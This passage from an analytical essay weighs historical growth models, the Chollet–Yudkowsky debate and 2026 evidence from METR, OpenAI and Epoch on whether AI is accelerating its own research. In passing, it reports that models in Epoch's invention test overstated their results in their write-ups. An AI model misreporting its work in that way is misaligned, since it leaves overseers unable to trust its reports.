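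growth rate of technology = g × population

growth rate of population = (g / land's share of output) × population

Here g is research productivity per person. Land's share matters because land is the input people can't increase. If its share is a third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. In the second equation, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so the population grows much faster than exponentially.

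Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. He found that each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher. The table compares some of his data with the growth his fitted line predicts.

| Year | Population | Yearly growth in the following period | Growth on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.09% |
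| 1000 | 265 million | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The early figures are rough, since the oldest come from archaeology. But random errors would tend to hide the pattern, because an estimate that is too low makes later growth look too high. The acceleration also began long before industrialization. Growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from then until 1600.

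A correlation over time could still have some other cause, so Kremer also used a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by size. The chance of that match arising at random is 1 in 24. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out, so a small society may fail even to keep its gains.

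Four or five regions is a small sample, and the regions differed in more than size. The model also fits the Americas badly. Kremer's calculation puts their population density in 1500 at about 0.06 people per square kilometre, but his population estimate implies 0.36.

In one variant of Kremer's model, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, so every further 1% takes more work than the last. Population growth still rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population. When Kremer combined the historical pattern with assumed modern growth rates, he got figures equivalent to a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6 in Jones's equation. The exact values depend heavily on his assumptions, but the variant shows that a loop can accelerate for thousands of years while each percentage gain gets harder.

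### One long curve or a few great leaps

A later paper, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tests whether the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size. In a discussion of the paper, the economic researcher David Roodman reads its result as rejecting strict proportionality, but replies that growth can accelerate without it. He estimates that since 10,000 BC the growth rate has risen with about the 0.55 power of world output. Each doubling of the economy would then raise its growth rate by 46%, instead of the 100% that strict proportionality implies, and the output curve would still go to infinity at a finite date.

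In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted such a curve to world output, with random shocks to represent events like the Black Death. He then checked whether each period's growth was surprising, given everything before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, so Roodman concludes that the 19th century probably broke with the earlier pattern. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

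There is more reason to doubt the third premise if history consisted of a few great leaps, such as farming and industry, than if it followed a single curve. On a single curve, ordinary inventions were enough to keep the loop accelerating. If there were leaps, acceleration may have depended on rare changes that nobody could produce on demand, though humanity still made more than one of them.

### Why the acceleration stopped

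World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman. Kremer's fuller model accounts for this slowdown. Families can raise only so many children, which limits how fast population can grow. Once technology improved faster than population could grow, income per person rose. At low incomes, people with more money had more surviving children, but at high incomes they had fewer.

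The economy's acceleration ended at around the same time. Slate Star Codex's *1960* plots how long the world economy took to double at different dates. The doubling times shrank along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in the 21st century, but they stopped following it around 1960.

Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. He argues that standard growth theory can explain both this steady growth and the earlier acceleration if it accounts for falling birth rates. *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* points out that a growing population is enough for steady growth, but acceleration requires extra output to produce extra people.

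On this account, the acceleration stopped because greater output no longer produced more potential inventors. An automated AI laboratory would restore that link, since better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If so, the human record is a better precedent for an explosion than the third premise implies.

Human population growth is a precedent for a very slow explosion, though. At the growth rates before 10,000 BC, population took about 95,000 years to double, and even at the 1968 peak it took 33 years. Growth slowed after that because success changed how people used their gains, which should also worry anyone who projects AI progress far ahead. AI progress could slow in a similar way if companies used most of their new chips to serve customers instead of doing research. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert suggested watching for this, reasoning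 that companies would give research priority if extra computing power really produced rapid progress.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, used civilisation's history to argue the opposite in a 2017 essay. He wrote that civilisation, which is made of books, computers and science as well as brains, already improves itself and has not exploded. He argued that better artificial brains would be one more part of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

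Chollet first denies that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method of solving problems beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that most of those possible problems come from worlds without any pattern, and ours has patterns. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a chance of heads of:

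(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule soon adapts to any fixed bias in the coin, so it is more general than always guessing 73%. It can't detect that heads and tails are alternating, but a person would, so a person is more general still. This reply succeeds, and the theorem doesn't limit how much more general than a person an AI could be.

Chollet's main argument is that intelligence depends on its setting. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human intelligence, and a gifted person born 10,000 years ago had few chances to use the gift. He concludes that improving the brain alone achieves little. Yudkowsky answers that evolution had no reason to make brains that could develop without things that were always present, such as other people. He adds that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot of it.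 AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself.

But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the program could play as many games as it needed and the rules determined who had won. Lambert observes that AI has exceeded people by the widest margins on tasks that its training environment captured completely. Building a good language model is not that kind of task. AI's results in mathematics extend Yudkowsky's point to a much richer subject, but one where answers are also unusually easy to check.

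Chollet then points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power or solve all the great open problems. Yudkowsky objects that people's brains differ too little for this to show much. Even John von Neumann, one of the 20th century's most gifted mathematicians, didn't have a brain 100 times larger than average or one that ran a million times faster. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that was a poor guide to what humans would do. The comparison with chimpanzees defeats the claim that intelligence can't bring much more power, but it doesn't show how hard the next such step would be, and the last one took evolution millions of years.

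According to Chollet, no individual could build an AI smarter than itself, because that takes billions of brains working over thousands of years. Yudkowsky replies that one system can outdo a civilisation's combined effort, as chess and Go programs have. A large group can also lose to one abler person, as when Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky's reply is stronger now than in 2017, because an automated laboratory would run many AIs that had already learned from what civilisation has written down.

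Their last dispute is about the historical record. Chollet says that self-improving systems, including armies, investments and science, run into bottlenecks and grow linearly or level off. He doubts that physics achieved more between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before. Yudkowsky answers that world output has grown exponentially, so people must have kept finding ways round the bottlenecks. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, but blames badly run institutions.

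The growth of world output refutes the claim that no self-improving system can grow exponentially. It is weaker evidence about discovery, because output also rises when there are more workers and machines. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet grants that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but says that another part of the system then becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky partly agrees. If AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, he would not be surprised to see progress speed up only fiftyfold. Bottlenecks would then have removed 95% of the speedup, but fifty years of progress would still happen in one.

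### Starting the loop and keeping it efficient

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, thought the self-improvement loop might never start. His *Self-improving AI* (2007) notes that researchers had tried for half a century to build a system that could keep improving itself, and had always failed. Critics called the idea the bootstrap fallacy. Hall has also argued that starting the loop takes greater-than-human ability, which the loop itself is supposed to produce.

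The objection is strong against a single machine that must improve itself unaided, because one AI with the ability of one researcher would add little to the work of a whole field. But AI can take over the easier parts of the work while people do the rest, and an AI of ordinary ability can run in thousands of copies. In this way, weak recursion can build the ability that strong recursion needs.

Paul Allen doubted that people could build even human-level AI, the starting point for an intelligence explosion, by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that this software must come from understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to accelerate massively, but his complexity brake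 implies that the science gets harder as it advances.

AI companies built capable systems from scratch, without a detailed theory of human or artificial intelligence. The complexity brake therefore applies less to building AI than to understanding it. Interconnects supports the brake by quoting a claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. In Kremer's model, however, growth depends on the total number of ideas, which can rise even as each person produces fewer.

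Lambert offers a more practical version of the idea, which he calls lossy self-improvement. Unlike Hall, he thinks the self-improvement loop has begun. He expects models to become central to their own development, but he also expects friction to waste more and more of the gain, so that progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert's strongest point is that an agent can lower a single measure of error, but a good model has to improve on many measures at once, and the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in getting it without making the model worse at other things. When his team trained Tülu 3, a small set of instruction-following data also improved the model's mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily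 improving a score. He expects each change to matter less as products add search, memory and other layers.

Lambert also points to company politics. Early automated experiments cost less than $1 million a day, but he doubts that executives will let AI systems direct billions of dollars' worth of computing power without people in charge. Keeping people in charge would slow the loop, though competition could lead executives to change their minds.

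A reader who thinks a software explosion is likely responded to Lambert's earlier essay criticising the *AI 2027* scenario. The reader wrote that *AI 2027* predicts the largest speed-ups from later systems that beat people at all of AI research, including its messy parts, rather than from coding alone. The two sides therefore agree that narrow optimisation isn't enough, but disagree about whether AI will learn to do the rest. Lambert's evidence is about the systems he has worked with. Friction also has to grow quickly to stop a loop. If it wasted half of every gain, the loop would be weaker but could still accelerate.

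### From "never shown" to "unlikely"

A sceptic could narrow the claim to strong recursion, which has no precedent. How much this lowers the odds depends on how many past cases were real attempts at strong recursion. As a rough estimate, Laplace's rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. That is about 1% after 100 failures, but 50% if there have been no attempts, which reflects only ignorance.

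People can't copy a trained brain, run it faster or redesign it, and very few scientists or societies have tried to redesign minds. The rest shouldn't be counted as failed attempts.

The one human feedback loop that accelerated did so by adding people, without making any of them think faster or better. AI researchers could be copied far more quickly than a human population grows, and each copy might also think faster or better.

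But a reason to set the human record aside is not evidence that machines will sustain breakthroughs that compound. Copies of one model may share its blind spots, a faster researcher still has to wait for training runs, and a system that can rewrite itself may fail to identify which changes would help. Yudkowsky says his reply only tests Chollet's arguments and doesn't make the full case for an explosion, and several of his answers show only that a limit is unproven.

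Past attempts to automate AI research are a closer comparison. They include the half-century of failures that Hall describes and AutoML, which tried to automate the choice of model designs. Lambert recalls immense excitement about AutoML during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, and says it never changed his job. Those failures count against the idea that any self-improving program will take off. They are weaker evidence about present systems, which, unlike earlier ones, can write code, read papers and run experiments.

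## What AI systems have achieved in AI research

AI systems now do much of the daily work at the companies that build them. The evidence from 2026 is fairly good on how much faster research has become, weaker on how much AI can do unaided, and weakest on whether it can supply new ideas.

### Two years of progress in one

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, until 29 October. They put in the time of about two and a half full-time employees, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed them test scores for unreleased models, records of staff numbers and computing power, and internal surveys, but withheld a few things it considered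 too sensitive.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes METR's findings on how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR estimates that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

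METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's progress to speed up, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but would not explain why it lasted. Progress also sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause.

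Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the removals make the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

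That judgement went against expectations. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR also says its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. It could be too high if METR gave too little weight to causes other than AI, to the index's focus on tasks with checkable answers, or to reasons why Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further recently, and because the index has sometimes understated changes in what AI can do in practice. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where test scores have not begun to rise much faster, yet AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

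The uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions once AI has doubled the pace of progress. In August, the company said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez says that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. The measurement is too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

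### What a doubling asks of researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have multiplied researchers' work by much more than two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to provide all of the extra progress. If methods used to provide half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If they used to provide two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.

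Cotra also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace therefore takes nine times the labour. The table shows the results of the same reasoning for other overall speed-ups. The lower figure in each range applies if better methods used to provide two-thirds of progress, and the higher figure applies if they provided half.

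| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in finding better methods | Increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 2.1 to 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 to 1.8 times | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 to 3 times | 6 to 9 times |
| 3 times | 4 to 5 times | 16 to 25 times |

Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. The increase in labour therefore has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the increase is about tenfold by now.

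Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model also said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* But the figure comes partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because making individuals faster does not necessarily speed up the company as much.

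A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, suggests a much smaller effect. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Someone whose work had sped up tenfold should have been willing to lose 90% of the team. Nobody had to act on these answers, and colleagues contribute ideas that agents may not, so the survey doesn't refute Cotra's figure, but it does show how much productivity estimates depend on the question asked.

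The doubling is also evidence about whether a shortage of experiments limits research. Cotra's square root is the σ = 1 case of Whitfill and Wu's formula. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited labour could only double research effort, and finding better methods two and a half times as fast would then require λ above 1. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, labour probably replaces experiments more easily than σ = 0.5 implies, or AI has made each experiment more useful. Alternatively, Anthropic's computing power for experiments may have grown faster than before. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

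### A faster trend or a single jump

The 1.9 figure is the ratio between the slopes of two lines, one before October 2025 and one after. Toby Ord has pointed out that the later line includes Mythos, a model from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that when Ord allows for a jump, he finds that progress became only about 1.4 times as fast. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well.

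Both readings still imply an acceleration, but by Cotra's reasoning a 1.4-fold speed-up would require only about three times the research labour. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. That is a fair defence of METR, but outsiders can't check the redacted reasons.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If agents caused Anthropic's doubling, it is odd that neither company has doubled its speed twice, once from reasoning models and once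 from agents. Perhaps Anthropic was late in getting the full benefit of training models to reason.

Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, shows that such a change can have a large effect. Epoch looked for acceleration since 2023 in four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence in three: its capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combination of mathematics tests. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted all three best. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves also fitted the individual measures well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

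Epoch's analysis is good evidence that progress sped up across the industry, but it provides little evidence about AI autonomy. The most likely cause is a training method that people developed. A single method of this kind can make progress two or three times as fast for years with hardly any help from AI, so acceleration alone isn't a sign that AI is improving AI.

OpenAI's figures give nostalgebraist's objection some support. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, reports that the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of Epoch's index. Epoch's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, so if agents had doubled progress at Anthropic, we might expect a bigger difference between the two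 figures. But the figures come from different versions of the index, and OpenAI's use of agents grew so recently that most of its effect may not have appeared yet.

METR's estimate of the speed-up also falls, to 1.4 times, when the comparison includes other companies' models, Bot Mutiny reports. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. Rodriguez says Karthik Tadepalli checked the acceleration against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

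Higher spending may explain part of the change. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, and leave open how much came from AI. This can be reconciled with METR's findings because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and a company also pays for staff, data, experiments and running its AI agents. If Anthropic spends more on agents and they speed up its research, higher spending and AI both explain the resulting progress.

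### What agents do without help

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The typical research employee's use of agents had grown 124-fold since December, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at public prices.

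OpenAI's results grew much less than its use of AI. Each contributor shipped several times as much code as before 2025. Experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, but by then OpenAI had more computing power as well as more agents. The company warned that these figures are easier to collect than to interpret.

OpenAI also estimated how often agents finish research tasks without help, sorted by how long a person would need.

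| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, though researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave better agents harder work, and overstate it if they learned which tasks agents are good at.

Naam thinks this kind of evidence undermines forecasts based on benchmarks. On METR's test, Claude Mythos Preview completed 80% of tasks that take people about four hours. In research work at OpenAI, agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take about 16 minutes, even after Naam adjusts for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. At Google the figure is about nine minutes. Estimates of these task lengths based on capability scores were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and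 Naam says the gap is widening.

The comparison is a useful warning, but the 80% standard understates what agents can do on long tasks. An agent that finished 80% of 16-minute tasks would finish fewer than 4% of four-hour tasks if it were equally likely to fail in each minute of work. OpenAI's agents finish 35% of tasks that take at least four hours, so something other than length must cause many of the failures.

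The kind of work is one likely cause. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of those that involved answering technical questions. Their success rate was only 35% for launching training runs, 29% for building environments for training and testing, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly AI takes over research tasks assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length, and these figures are evidence against that assumption.

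Anthropic reports a similar rise in autonomy. In a September 2026 post, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings of their contribution, which may be inaccurate. By an earlier measure, each engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity.

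METR's interviews suggest that most of the speedup doesn't come from the 26%. Staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. OpenAI's data from August also show that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. This pattern is still what Dean Ball calls weak recursion.

### Who has the ideas

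OpenAI's November report also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the staff responsible for initial training said people had come up with every central idea and AI had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

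This is a small change, and the evidence for it is a few people's memories of conversations in which credit is hard to divide. It still matters for the third premise because the work was on a leading model rather than a test problem. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that agents lack research taste and produce low-quality work that people have to check closely.

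AI can also change which ideas succeed without inventing any. An Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". People still come up with the ideas, but testing them now takes so little effort that it is worth trying ones they would never have had time for. If progress comes mainly from trying many ideas, this could speed it up a lot.

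Controlled tests better separate AI's ideas from people's. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the trial that Kapoor and colleagues cite. Agents worked on two research questions from unpublished papers, so they could not have learned the answers from the published literature. They completed both projects autonomously, including all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and the original authors may have judged the results harshly because they had already answered the questions themselves.

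In October, Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups, which would be a serious problem in a laboratory where nobody checked them. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

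This is the clearest evidence that AI was still weak at coming up with new ideas in 2026, though the comparison is demanding. Epoch picked a successful human method from everything researchers had tried, while the models had limited budgets. A fairer comparison would give the same problem and budget to several human experts who don't know the answer.

TasteVal, a test that Jaffe and Sherburn published in the same month, compares AI directly with people. A model or a human expert designs experiments and draws conclusions from them. The same coding agent runs the experiments for everyone, so the test separates choosing experiments from programming skill. Across eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts.

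That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, it grew about tenfold by October. This implies that the best models were about a quarter as efficient as the best experts in December and overtook them in the summer. Few measures of research ability have changed so quickly. The result is also evidence against the claim that agents lack research taste, at least on problems someone has set for them.

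The results of TasteVal and Epoch's test seem to conflict because the two measure different abilities. A researcher can be very good at choosing the next experiment on a given problem without being able to invent a method that changes how everyone trains models. TasteVal tests the first ability, which is close to searching through options that can be checked fairly quickly. Epoch's task requires something closer to a new concept, although its result can also be measured. Neither test measures whether a model can decide which problems are worth working on.

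### The gain in each generation

Even if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, that doesn't show whether each model adds more than the one before it did, because the rate also depends on how often new models arrive. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that Anthropic's models now gain about 29 index points a year, so a doubling would imply about 15 a year before the acceleration. The table shows two hypothetical ways the rate could have risen from 15 to about 30.

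| | New models a year | Points gained by each | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| More frequent models | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Bigger steps | 3 | 10 | 30 |

In the middle row, each model adds the same amount as before. In the last row, each new model adds twice as much as the old ones did, but that gain could be a constant 10 points per model. Nathan Lambert's condition requires the gains to keep growing, for example from 5 points to 7, then 10, then 14. Such a pattern takes several generations of models to see, and METR's faster period lasted only a year.

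It isn't clear what to count as a generation. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, but dprkay infers from the dates that some of the internal models are versions of models the public already has. The gap between the internal and public versions was less than two points in each case, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Counting these versions as separate generations would make the steps between generations look smaller and more frequent.

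A doubled pace could also fade, hold steady or lead to runaway acceleration. If it fades, METR's finding is compatible with Naam's estimate that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

Delays also make the present pace harder to interpret. A model can affect its successors only after researchers have learned to use it, run experiments with it and trained something new with the results. Anthropic finished the last of its unreleased models in September or October 2026, around when METR's data end. The models that staff said made them 12 times as productive had therefore contributed little to the progress METR measured. Most of that progress came with help from earlier, weaker models.

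## What evidence would tell the two views apart

Both views predict much of what AI companies now report. Progress would double in speed at the start of a runaway and also during a burst that later fades. The table lists what each view predicts, starting with three observations that fit both.

| Observation | If engineering gains compound | If the sceptics are right |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes more of the code | Expected | Expected |
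| The pace of progress doubles once | Expected | Expected |
| Each unit of progress takes more effort than the last | Expected | Expected |
| Progress with computing power held fixed | Stays fast and may accelerate | Slows after an initial burst |
| Speed-up from one model generation to the next | Holds steady or grows | Shrinks |
| Generation times | Keep falling, with no loss in what each generation gains | Stop falling at the length of a training run, or fall only as gains shrink |
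| Output per unit of machine labour | Falls much more slowly than machine labour grows | Falls almost as fast as machine labour grows |
| Success at ideas that nobody can check cheaply | Improves, or turns out to matter little | Stays rare, and progress stalls without it |

Suppose someone thinks an intelligence explosion has a 20% chance, then sees a result that is three times as likely if one is coming as if one isn't. Their estimate should rise to about 43%. Even an impressive result should leave the estimate at 20% if it is equally likely either way.

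### Three generations of models

A company could measure how much each of three new models speeds up its research. The table shows two sets of results it might get.

| Model | Fading record: rise in pace | Pace compared with the start | Growing record: rise in pace | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 times | 2.0 | 1.2 times | 1.2 |
| Second | 1.5 times | 3.0 | 1.5 times | 1.8 |
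| Third | 1.2 times | 3.6 | 2.0 times | 3.6 |

The fading record suggests a boost that is wearing off, while the growing record suggests a loop that is gaining strength. Both end at the same pace, but if the company works with each model for a year, the fading record amounts to 8.6 years of progress at the old pace, compared with 6.6 for the growing record. The growing record is therefore more worrying even though it looks less impressive at first.

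A simple model of automation can produce both records. If research needs every task in fixed proportion and AI does its share instantly, research runs at its original pace divided by the share of tasks left to people. In the fading record, successive AI models do 50%, 67% and then 72% of the tasks. Each AI model adds about a third as many tasks as the one before. If that continued, automation would level off at 75% of tasks and research would run at four times its original pace.

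In the growing record, AI does 17% of the tasks, then 44%, then 72%. The second and third models add equal numbers of tasks, but the third raises the pace more because fewer tasks remain, so the growing record doesn't prove that AI itself is improving faster and faster. One more step of the same size would automate everything, and the returns ratio would then determine whether progress kept accelerating.

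The dates of the models also matter. If the three generations in the fading record took 12, 7 and 3 months, the pace rose by about 6% a month throughout, so its growth was not fading.

Changes in the computing power available for research could distort either record. If the company's supply of chips began to grow faster, and this alone multiplied the pace by 1.25 in the second generation and 1.67 in the third, AI's own contribution to the growing record would be a factor of 1.2 in every generation. If the company instead moved chips from research to serving customers, and this cut the pace to 0.75 of what it would have been in the second generation and 0.6 in the third, AI would have doubled the pace in every generation of the fading record.

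Spending has been speeding up. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power. But combined growth can accelerate even if no single company's growth does. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate moves towards tenfold as Anthropic's share of the total rises. Measures of the best AI model from any company could accelerate for the same reason when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

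Real estimates are also much less precise than the ones in this example. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's speed-up is 1.5 to 2.8, so a similar measurement could not reliably distinguish a rise of 1.5 from one of 2.0. Zvi recounts that successive estimates for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 were at least 1.5, then about 1.7, then about 1.9. These are increasingly good estimates of a single speed-up, because all three compare recent progress with the same earlier period and the later ones include newer models.

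### Experiments that would measure the parameters

Companies increased their researchers, computing power and data together, so the effect of each is hard to estimate from past records. Proposed experiments would vary them one at a time.

One experiment would randomly assign research teams different computing budgets and measure how much each team improves AI software. If teams with small budgets do nearly as well, a shortage of chips matters less to a software explosion. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary labour, which is necessary to estimate both σ (how easily thinking replaces experiments) and λ (the duplication parameter).

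The variations in thinking would have to be large. With equal weights on thinking and computing power and a λ of 0.6, four times as much thinking makes research 1.3 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 1.6 times as fast if σ is 2. Differences in talent between teams could easily hide that gap. Under the same assumptions, a hundred times as much thinking makes research 1.5 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 7.7 times as fast if σ is 2. A company could run a hundred times as many agents for a test, though it couldn't hire a hundred times as many people.

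The answer strongly affects what estimates of the returns ratio, λ/β, imply. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, all of which imply acceleration after full automation. But if σ is 1 and computing power has two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending at leading companies, the ratio has to exceed 3 for research to accelerate, well above all three estimates.

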